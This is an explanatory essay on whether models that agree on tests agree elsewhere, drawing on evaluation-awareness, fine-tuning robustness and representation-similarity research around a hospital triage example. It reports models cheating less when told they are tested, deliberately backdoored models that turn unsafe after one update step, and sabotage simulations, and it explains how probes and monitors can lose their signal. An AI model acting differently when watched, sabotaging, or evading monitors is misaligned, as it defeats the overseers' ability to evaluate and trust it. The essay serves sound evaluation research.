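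How much a model's behavior depends on signs of testing can change from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that offered a chance to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Without the line, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. With it, the rates were 53% and 7%. An evaluator who announced the test would therefore find an improvement of 46 percentage points, twice the 23 points found by one who didn't. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also changed the prompt rather than anything inside the model. Still, it is a small example of the hospital's problem, because a comparison made only with the opening line would have overstated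 the improvement seen without it.

### What access to internals leaves unsolved

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's internal activity at each step of a test, along with its inputs and actions. This record can distinguish two models that give identical answers but differ in their activity. He doesn't claim that this solves the problem, partly because the record still covers only the histories that arise in the test. When a model like the one with the harmless component is tested, that component produces the answers, and its activity may look much like a safe model's. An evaluator who has the weights has, in principle, all the information she needs, because the weights determine what the model will do on every input. But she has to work out from billions of numbers what the model would do in situations she hasn't tried.

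Finding an internal difference also doesn't show that it is dangerous. Heidari and colleagues examined published versions of the Olmo 3 models from several stages of training. They could already detect the distinction between tests and real use after pre-training, before the models were trained to act as assistants. It became clearer with the first round of fine-tuning and then stayed much the same. A network trained on a great deal of text can evidently distinguish an exam question from a conversation, and a safe model might do so too. The safety question is whether the model acts on the distinction. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects dependable good behavior rather than behavior confined to certain conditions.

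Steering addresses that question more directly, but it also has limits. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made one model return empty responses, so a change in behavior may reflect damage to the model. If suppressing a pattern changes nothing, the model may also represent tests in a way the researchers didn't find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

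Hubinger acknowledges that his proposal faces a related difficulty because developers have no settled way to prove they understand a model. One candidate, causal scrubbing, starts from an explanation of which internal parts produce a behavior. Researchers replace the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behavior stays the same. Hubinger objects that a developer could pass this test without learning anything about how the model works, by declaring every part of the network relevant so that there is nothing to replace.

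## The case for testing models under the changes they will meet

The hospital may never use the exact model that its developer tested. It might fine-tune the model on its own patient messages, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or move it from the appointment desk to the emergency department. Supporters of a third position would still judge models by behavior, but would make each of these changes and then test again. This can expose a hidden difference without anyone inspecting the weights. For example, networks A and B stop giving the same outputs after one identical training step.

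The purpose of a change is a poor guide to whether it will make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. Safety improved consistently in UltraMedical and worsened in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, while the effect in MedGemma depended on model size. The study therefore recommends making safety evaluation mandatory when developing medical models. Yet Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that evaluators often test only the original model. This can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

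### Stress tests for a named requirement

D'Amour and colleagues recommend starting with a contract, an explicit statement of how the model should behave that a test could prove false. A stress test uses inputs designed to prove the contract false. The hospital's contract might be that a patient's urgency rating depends on her symptoms and not on how she words them. A stratified stress test would divide existing messages into groups, for example by whether the writer is a native speaker, and compare the model's accuracy across them. A shifted test would measure average accuracy on messages that differ in a specific way, such as those from a clinic in another region. A contrastive test would reword one message at a time and check whether the rating changes.

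*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a contrastive test of this kind on the open model Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned version of it. Colloquial rewording changed the fine-tuned model's urgency assessment in 10 of the 34 cases (29.4%) it had first judged correctly. The rate was 21.1% for the original and about 5.1% for the leading models. With so few cases, the gap between the two Qwen models could be due to chance.

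A stress test samples inputs without changing the weights. If the messages are a fair sample from the new clinic, a good result supports a claim about average accuracy there, but not about other requirements. D'Amour and colleagues found that among models with equal scores on ordinary tests, success on one stress test was often a poor guide to success on another. They consider covering the possible failures a major challenge because it requires knowledge of the field. They would rather evaluators build tests for each application than settle on standard benchmarks.

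*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much a list of requirements leaves out. It treats each requirement as a draw from a larger population. An evaluator measures how often the model fails on the requirements used in training and how often it fails on newly drawn ones. The difference is the mis-alignment gap. If the model fails 2% of the time on the known requirements and 12% on the new ones, the gap is ten percentage points, and testing only on the known requirements would have understated the failure rate. If it fails 40% of the time on both, the gap is zero, so a small gap is reassuring only when failures on the known requirements are also rare. The guarantee holds for a model of any complexity, but someone must be able to draw new requirements fairly. If a hospital asks three of its doctors to write them, the sample will reflect those doctors' concerns rather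 than the larger population.

### Testing after sample updates

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, urge evaluators to test models after changing their weights as well, because, as they prove, no test of a model's current outputs can certify its behavior after further training. Their definition of robustness starts from a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an answer that the model must not give to it. V is the data used for the update. One training step changes the weights from θ to

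θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where L is the model's error on V, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The model is robust to V if, for every α of zero or more, the updated model still gives none of the forbidden answers. With α at zero the weights don't change, so a robust model must also pass the ordinary test. Bakman and colleagues call this a minimal requirement, since real fine-tuning takes many steps.

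A claim of robustness in this sense always concerns a particular V, and the choice of V can decide the result. Bakman and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 to become unsafe after one update step. Before any update, a classifier judged 95.4% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions safe. One step on 32 general-purpose examples reduced that share to 8.5%. After one step on school math problems instead, the share was still 92.3%, so an evaluator who tried only the math update would have missed the danger. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models.

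Even fine-tuning on the same data can give different results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, repeating each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from randomness in how the model picked its words. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), changing the seed, the training software or the data has also overturned earlier conclusions about two safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning.

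An evaluator who tests a model after updates drawn at random from those users will make can estimate what share of such updates leave it safe. If she picks a few updates by hand, she learns only about those few. Either way, she assumes that her test still measures the same thing after the update, and that assumption can be wrong. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and scored the answers with an automatic classifier. They detected no change in English, but the share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean, so a developer who retested only in the languages used for training could have missed it.

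The classifier also exaggerated the rise. In one of the three training runs it counted an increase of 14.1 percentage points, while three native Korean speakers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. Across the runs, the share of answers to harmless Korean prompts that it flagged was 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change of style. Fine-tuning can also make the standard test unsuitable. A model fine-tuned to give yes-or-no answers can become unable to write coherent replies to ordinary safety prompts, so *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) suggests recasting the prompts in the format of the new task.

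### Testing the process that makes the model

In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), a short talk, Adam Kalai of OpenAI proposes testing the program that trains a model instead of the finished model. Researchers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people, and a small program that checks whether the outcome counts as a failure. They would run the whole training process in each environment, including any safety steps, and observe what the resulting model does there. A failure might be unfair treatment of some group, or an AI taking control. Because the environments are simulated, the researchers could let a disaster run its course.

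In Kalai's scheme, the evaluator samples environments. If the process fails in a share ε of all environments, its chance of passing in all n independently drawn ones is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 5%, the chance of passing in all 59 of 59 environments is just under 5%, so that result is fairly strong evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. Kaur's calculation for prompts has the same form, but each of Kalai's trials is an entire training run.

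The guarantee extends to reality only if the real world is a plausible draw from the same collection of environments. Kalai admits that this is odd to arrange, since researchers have to invent the collection to fit the one world they care about. He still prefers a wide range of simulations to a single careful one, because researchers who get the single one wrong have no guarantee. He compares this to trying a treatment on many people, or even animals, before relying on it for one patient. He reports no experiments, and he grants that the simulations might be too simple or too strict, that the cost is high, and that people would have to be persuaded to adopt the method.

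If the same program trained the hospital's old and new models, a result of this kind could cover both, even if they disagreed on every test. But it would no longer apply if the developer had changed the program, as developers usually do between versions. The result also concerns how often the process fails. A process that fails in 2% of environments could still have failed in the one that produced the hospital's model.

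### How quickly the tests multiply

Suppose the hospital might fine-tune on any of 20 data sets, with 5 training settings for each, and then merge the result with any of 3 other models. That makes 20 × 5 = 100 training runs and 100 × 3 = 300 merged models. If it repeats each training run with five seeds, as Fraser and colleagues did, there are 500 runs and 1,500 merged models. Doing this for both the old model and the new one gives 3,000 merged models. At about 3,700 prompts per model, Kaur's figure for detecting a small difference in the rate of harm, the hospital would need to score 11.1 million answers. Testing two levels of compression would again double the number of models and answers, though not the number of training runs.

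The number of trials grows quickly in research too. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering and searched 40 training configurations for each pair, for a total of 7,560 trials. Testing one model many times takes little compute compared with retraining it, so most of the results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) come from a single trained model.

The hospital can save money by testing a random sample of the 300 combinations. As with Kalai's environments, if 59 sampled combinations all passed, the hospital would have good evidence that fewer than 5% of the 300 are dangerous. It still wouldn't know whether the combination it eventually chooses is dangerous.

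### Changes nobody listed and tests a model can recognize

People who would test only the current model can object that nobody can list the changes it will meet. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 modified versions of four small open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Those it examined more closely included versions trained to write code, versions trained on harmful material, and versions whose makers had removed the tendency to refuse. A sample of updates drawn before release could not include training on a data set assembled a year later.

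Those who favor looking inside models object instead that a model able to recognize a test before fine-tuning may still recognize it afterward. More varied and realistic scenarios may not prevent this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the transcripts less test-like than those from the basic version of Petri, an existing auditing tool, 74% of the time. But when asked, both Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could still tell the simulations from real use. Souly and colleagues add that their tests could miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

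This objection may apply less to Kalai's scheme than to the other two. A model trained from the start inside a simulated environment has no experience of the real world to compare it with. But synthetic text that resembles ours would probably mention simulations and tests, so the model could still come to suspect that it is in one.

### Limiting the claim to permitted changes

One reply to the first objection is that a safety claim needs to cover only the changes that the model's user will permit. The hospital could decide to fine-tune only on one set of its own messages, with one training setting, and never merge. That would reduce the 300 combinations to a single kind of update, which it could repeat with a few seeds. If it has already fine-tuned the model, it can test the version it will use instead of sampling updates. Sample updates are useful when the hospital has to decide something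 before the change, such as which of two models to pay to fine-tune. They are also useful for models that keep adapting while in use, since nobody can test every new version.

The hospital has less control over the model's inputs than over its weights. It can limit the model to certain tasks, but it can't stop patients from describing their symptoms in new ways. Permitting fewer changes also doesn't make the remaining tests harder for the model to recognize as tests.

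The reply also works only if someone can enforce the list. Hossain and colleagues explain that a company that keeps its weights private can control fine-tuning through its own service, but anyone can modify and redistribute published weights without oversight. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a LessWrong post about the work of Bakman and colleagues, suggests relying more on safeguards outside the model, which stay in place when the weights change. A commenter objected that more capable models might find such safeguards easier to fool. The hospital can still keep an outside filter running after each update, but a developer who publishes weights can't make anyone else use one.

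## How much the inside can differ when the outputs agree

Networks A and B have two weights each, so the only way they can differ while both multiplying every input by 6 is for one weight to be larger and the other smaller. Larger networks can differ in many more ways while their outputs agree. Some of these differences only relabel the parts, while others affect how the network responds when someone changes it or gives it an unfamiliar input. An evaluator who finds an internal difference between the hospital's old and new models needs to know which kind it is before anyone worries about it.

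### Changes that leave every output the same

The simplest way to change a network's inside without changing its outputs is to reorder the neurons in a layer. Each neuron has incoming weights, which determine its activity, and outgoing weights, which carry that activity to the next layer. If an engineer swaps two neurons and moves all their weights with them, the next layer receives the same total. Three neurons have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. For 1,024 neurons, the number of orders has more than 2,600 digits.

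Rescaling depends on the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activity. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its activity by α, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. Network B is network A rescaled with α = 1/2. α has to be positive because a ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. A network with the weights −2 and −3 matches A if the middle neuron passes its value on unchanged, but with a ReLU in the middle, A outputs zero for every negative input and the other network outputs zero for every positive one.

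The engineer can also add neurons. She can duplicate the middle neuron of network A and halve the outgoing weight of each copy to 1.5. For input 1, each copy then has the value 2, and the output is still 6. Or she can insert an idle neuron with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that none of its activity reaches the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use such changes to build networks that compute exactly the same function with very different patterns of internal activity. For most networks, even those with two layers, the full set of equivalent solutions is too complicated to work out.

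If every image in a data set has a black corner, the pixel there is always zero, so the weights attached to it can also take any value without changing an output. Braun and colleagues include this among the changes that preserve a network's function, but it does so only for inputs like those in the data set. The original and altered networks could produce different outputs for an image with a white corner, so they are test equivalent on that data set without being functionally equivalent.

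### What exact agreement implies, and what near agreement doesn't

An engineer who makes a function-preserving change to a network knows how the new network is related to the original. If two models come from separate training runs but give the same outputs for every input, what else they must have in common is less obvious. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for a broad class of models that choose among a fixed list of outputs, including image classifiers and language models that predict the next word.

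Such a model turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its final representation. It also stores a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. To score an output, it multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, written f(x)·g(y). This score is called a logit. The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

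where the sum runs over every possible output y′.

Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves the scores unchanged. So does applying any invertible linear map to f(x), meaning a combination of rotations, reflections and stretches that loses no information, as long as g(y) changes to compensate. According to the theorem, which goes back to earlier work, the final representations of two models of this class can differ only by such a map if the models give the same probabilities for every input and one of them meets a diversity condition. In that case, f(x) = A f′(x) for every x, where f′ is the second model's representation and A is a fixed, invertible matrix.

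The diversity condition requires both the representations and the stored lists to vary in all M directions. A model needs more than M possible outputs to satisfy it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 possible word pieces and at most a few thousand dimensions.

A difference of this kind is a change of coordinates. If a probe detects deception in the second model by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in f′(x), some weighted sum of the numbers in f(x) will give exactly the same reading in the first model. But the theorem covers only the representation just before the scores. The two models may have different numbers of layers and compute that representation in quite different ways, and extending the result to earlier layers is an open problem. The theorem also assumes that the models agree on every input, which separately trained models almost never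 do.

In practice, then, the evaluator will have models that agree closely. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single input it is

Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)),

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities and the sum again covers all outputs. Nielsen and colleagues average it over the inputs in the data. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037 nats. It is zero only when the probabilities are identical. But because p(y) multiplies each term, improbable outputs hardly count. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, they disagree by a factor of 1,000, yet the word contributes only about 0.000007 nats.

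Because KL divergence gives little weight to improbable outputs, two models can have similar outputs without having similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map comes close to matching their final representations. We can picture the stored lists g(y) as arrows from the center of a circle, one for each label, with each input's representation pointing roughly along the arrow for its correct label. The second model has the same arrows with the labels shuffled, and each input's representation moves with its label, so cats might be next to dogs in one model and next to trucks in the other.

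When the arrows are short, neighboring labels get a substantial share of the probability, so the shuffle noticeably changes the outputs. As the arrows lengthen, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct label, so the shuffle barely affects the outputs, even though the representations haven't moved. In a simulation, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 units reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of the linear similarity of their representations, which runs from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. By the same reasoning, two language models could both refuse a request almost every time and still differ in what they are most likely to do when they don't refuse.

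A similar shuffle also occurs without anyone arranging it. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one model's final representation, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, but after retraining they lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly the same average loss on test images, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without having nearly equal outputs. Each final representation also had only two numbers, far fewer than in a normal classifier. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks tended to be more alike in both their outputs and their representations, so large models may differ less internally than the theorem allows.

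### What a distilled model keeps

Developers often make a smaller copy of a model by distillation. They train a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of the original model, called the teacher, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between them. A hospital that wanted a cheaper version of its model might well end up with such a student.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose comparing the scores instead of the probabilities. Their logit distance, d, is the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' lists of scores, after shifting each list so that its mean is zero. Improbable outputs count in full, since a factor of 1,000 between two small probabilities is still a gap of about 6.9 between scores. They prove that the linear similarity of the final representations is at least

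1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. If d is small enough, the representations must be almost a linear map of each other.

A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if every output's probability always stays at or above some minimum, τ. Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible words, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least about 23 million. To guarantee that d is below 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

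The experiments suggest that the weakness of this guarantee matters in practice. One used SUB, a set of artificial bird images, each labeled with one of 33 classes and an attribute such as crest color. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers so that a linear probe could read both the class and the attribute from the final representation. Students trained to minimize KL divergence named the birds even more accurately than their teachers, but a linear probe on the students' representations identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance, which is 1 in 33. Students trained to match the scores kept much more of the attribute information, although probe accuracy for one version was still 17 percentage points below the teacher's. These students were less accurate at naming the birds.

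On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the two methods produced students with nearly the same accuracy, 48% with KL divergence and 49% with score matching. But the students' average linear similarity to the teacher was 0.52 with KL divergence and about 0.77 with score matching.

The bird experiment only partly separates representations from outputs. The students that lost the attribute were trained to minimize KL divergence from the teacher, yet they ended up with a higher divergence than the students trained on scores, so they also matched the teacher's outputs less well. The information may also still be there, since a more complicated classifier might recover it where a linear probe failed. The result is still a warning for anyone who monitors a model by reading its internal activity, because a student can perform the task as well as the teacher and lack the signal that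 the monitor relied on, even after someone retrains the probe.

### Every solution to a small task

Braun and colleagues describe every solution for a much simpler kind of network, with two layers and no ReLU. The first weight matrix, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns that into the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same output, but it would have no hidden layer to study.

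Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, just as α did for a single neuron. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. If the columns of X are the training inputs, the hidden activity of every solution with the lowest possible error has the form

H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX.

The first term carries the information the task requires. The data determine S and V, but Q can be any matrix that keeps the required pieces of information distinct. The second term carries features that vary among the inputs but don't affect the correct output. Pᵢ picks out those features, and Γ₁ determines how they appear in the hidden layer. Γ₁ can also be almost any matrix, as long as the output weights can cancel what it adds.

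This leaves enough freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity into a picture. In one task, the network learned where each of several items belonged in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the items' hidden activity, plotted as points, has the shape of an elephant. Its outputs on the training data are as accurate as those of any other solution. In the solutions that keep the hidden activity and the output weights as small as possible, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden activity. The data determine exactly how similar, so the similarities are the same in all of these solutions.

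In this setting, a network's hidden activity on one task, however orderly, gives no information about its error on a second task. Suppose every training input has a zero in its last position. The weights attached to that position don't affect the hidden activity on the first task, but they do affect the response to any new input with a nonzero number there. Two networks could therefore have identical hidden activity throughout the first task and very different errors on the second. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't distinguish the orderly solutions from the others either.

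Noise in the weights does. Braun and colleagues calculate the expected error when small random numbers disturb every weight. Apart from a part that is the same for all solutions, it is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

the squared size of the hidden activity plus the squared size of the output weights. For network A with input 1, this is 2² + 3² = 13. For network B it is 1² + 6² = 37. The same small disturbance therefore causes nearly three times as much expected squared error in B, although A and B agree on every input. The lowest possible value is 12, when both weights are √6. In larger networks, the solutions that minimize this sum are precisely those whose hidden activity follows the structure of the task. The elephant costs nothing in accuracy until something disturbs the weights.

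The same freedom makes it harder to compare networks by their hidden activity. When Braun and colleagues used one network's activity to predict another's, how well this worked depended mainly on which types of solution the two networks had, and much less on whether they computed the same function. In another simulation, they trained a linear decoder, which works like a probe, on a network's hidden activity and then moved the network from one solution to the next. The decoder's error rose quickly while the network's outputs stayed the same.

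To test whether any of this holds for nonlinear networks, they trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the network to choose the same digit as before for every training image. This ensures only item-by-item agreement, so the network's probabilities and its answers to new images could still change.

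### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks produced by ordinary training with networks produced by an unusual alternative. Each network draws one picture. It takes the position of a pixel as input and outputs the pixel's color, so running it on every position shows its whole behavior within the frame. Recording a single hidden neuron's activity at every position gives a picture of that activity.

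One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time and randomly changed the networks behind the ones she chose, sometimes combining two. Visitors built on one another's choices and eventually arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing the function it computed. They then trained a second network, with the same arrangement of layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look the same.

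In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides match only in the finished picture. The 12 layers before it contain irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues next varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed how wide the skull's mouth opened and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight smeared the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained one the stem changed along with the size of the fruit. They chose the printed examples to show both methods at their best and released the complete set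 so readers could check.

They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because features that should vary independently change together. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce the fractured kind, and that it may do so in large language models too.

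Kumar and colleagues ran two tests of whether the disorder was only an effect of the chosen coordinates, in which case rotating the hidden activity would reveal tidy features. First, they re-expressed the activity along its directions of greatest variation, which made the layers of the trained skull network look only slightly more organized. Second, they varied groups of weights along random directions, a test whose result doesn't depend on how the axes are rotated. The evolved skull still changed in recognizable ways, and the trained one still became distorted.

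The direct evidence comes from three pictures and very small networks. For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely on odd failures. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this to suggest that the model used different procedures for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they acknowledge that this could be because its arithmetic had become unified or because its training had covered more cases. The GPT-3 inconsistency also shows up in the answers, so it isn't an example of models that differ only on the inside.

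Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, object that the evidence for unified representations is limited because the pictures were produced through human selection. They also show that gradient descent can produce better organized networks than the original comparison suggests. When they kept the evolved network's distinctive wiring and retrained its other weights, the resulting network was partly organized, with many symmetrical patterns. Repeatedly removing near-duplicate neurons from a trained network and retraining the rest had a similar effect, but only when the network had a suitable number of layers. They score organization by the share of weights that can change while an AI judge still recognizes the picture. A weight whose change has no visible effect would also count, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the weights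 control meaningful features.

A penalty during training can also help. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw the butterfly and a second to compress the first's hidden activity. They rewarded the first network when its activity was easy to compress. Its picture was nearly identical to one from a network trained without the penalty, but its hidden patterns followed the butterfly's structure much better. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original skull comparison, so this is a refinement by the same group, not an independent test.

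*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an independent test using a version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. Changing single weights in the network that generated one of the skulls produced fairly smooth variations that mostly still looked like skulls, but no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth or an eye. Fracture therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and it depends on the training method as well as the picture.

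Both of the hospital's models come from conventional training, so they might be fractured in much the same way. The skulls show how much internals can differ, but not how much two successive versions of a product are likely to differ.

### Changes of coordinates and changes with consequences

Braun and colleagues also used digit recognition to test which internal differences have effects. They trained eight ReLU networks and made altered versions of each by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, adding idle ones, or changing the weights for directions in which the training images never vary. With almost no noise, none of these changes raised the error on test images. When they added random noise to the weights, the networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle neurons got worse faster than the originals. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. When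 they added noise to the images instead, only the networks with altered weights for the unvarying directions got worse, because the noise added variation in those directions.

Reordering a network's hidden units is just a change of coordinates. Any disturbance of the original network's weights has an exact counterpart in the reordered network, with the same effect on the output. The reordering matters only if someone fails to account for it, for example by averaging the two networks' weights position by position. Rotating the hidden activity of a linear network is equally harmless, because it doesn't change the size of the activity or the output weights.

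Rescaling a network does not change any of its answers, but it can make the network much more sensitive to changes in its weights. Similarly, the linear map in the theorem on exact agreement preserves everything that a weighted sum can compute from the final representation, but it may change how well the model tolerates noise in its weights if it stretches some directions more than others. Whether a difference is only a change of coordinates therefore depends on whether the weights will stay fixed.

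Two networks that differ only in directions the data doesn't use still compute different functions, so the difference is more than a choice of coordinates, even though the data didn't reveal it. Models whose KL divergence is small but not zero also compute different functions. The difference between the skull networks remains under any rotation of the axes, and changing one weight at a time exposes it. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reports that this difference also affects how much a network forgets when fine-tuned on part of the picture, but only if the new material fits the existing representation.

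If the hospital runs exactly the weights the developer tested, it can ignore every internal difference that no input could reveal. But if it compresses the model, every weight changes slightly, and a difference in scale like the one between A and B could determine which of two equally accurate models still works afterward.

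## Whether models that agree on a test agree on new inputs

If the hospital runs its new model exactly as the developer supplied it, the remaining worry is that a patient will send a message unlike anything in the test. Researchers can train the same model many times and measure how much the copies that agree on a test differ on unfamiliar inputs.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. To use BERT for a task, researchers add a small classifier on top and fine-tune the whole network. The task here was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

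McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pre-trained BERT model on the same examples. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier and the order of the examples. On the standard test, which came from the same source as the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average, whereas two models with this accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only about 72%.

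The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which McCoy and Linzen had helped to build. In one type of item, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". People easily see that the first doesn't imply the second. The copies' accuracy on such items ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have given 50%.

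A score of zero on a two-way choice suggests that a model is consistently applying a wrong rule. The weaker copies behaved as if a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words, a shortcut known as lexical overlap. This shortcut usually gives the right answer in the training data, where sentences that follow from one another tend to share many words. It also gives the right answer on part of HANS, and all the copies did well on those items.

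The copies differed on only some of the inputs where the shortcut fails. Accuracy varied dramatically in only one of HANS's six main categories, and even there no copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, where a model must recognize, for example, that "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply that the student stopped the doctor. By testing one copy, an evaluator could have learned roughly how all 100 handled passives, but very little about how the others handled swapped subjects and objects.

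HANS consists of artificial sentences designed to make shortcuts give wrong answers, so these failure rates don't measure how often the copies would make mistakes in ordinary use. Still, the result shows that high agreement on one set of inputs can reveal little about agreement on another.

### Where the copies differ inside

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers responsible. They took the ten copies that had done best and the ten that had done worst on the HANS items where lexical overlap misleads. They then used two methods to compare the copies' internal activity on items from the standard data.

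The first method, stitching, feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. For example, suppose network A multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while network B multiplies it by 1 and then by 6, so both multiply it by 6 overall. Joining A's first step to B's second gives a network that multiplies by 12, but inserting a connecting layer that halves the signal brings this back to 6. Researchers often train such a layer so that differences a simple conversion can remove don't affect the result. Brown and colleagues left it out because copies fine-tuned from the same starting weights don't seem to differ by rearrangements such as reordered neurons.

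The second method, centered kernel alignment or CKA, compares patterns of activity without running a combined network. It gives both networks the same inputs and calculates

CKA = ‖C₁₂‖² / (‖C₁₁‖ ‖C₂₂‖).

Here C₁₂ is a table of how strongly each neuron in the first network varies together with each neuron in the second, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the same kind of table for each network with itself, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and higher values mean more similar activity. The middle neuron is always twice as active in A as in B. If its activity in B has variance v, the top of the fraction is (2v)² and the bottom is 4v × v, so the CKA is 1. CKA therefore doesn't detect the difference in scale that stitching without a connecting layer does.

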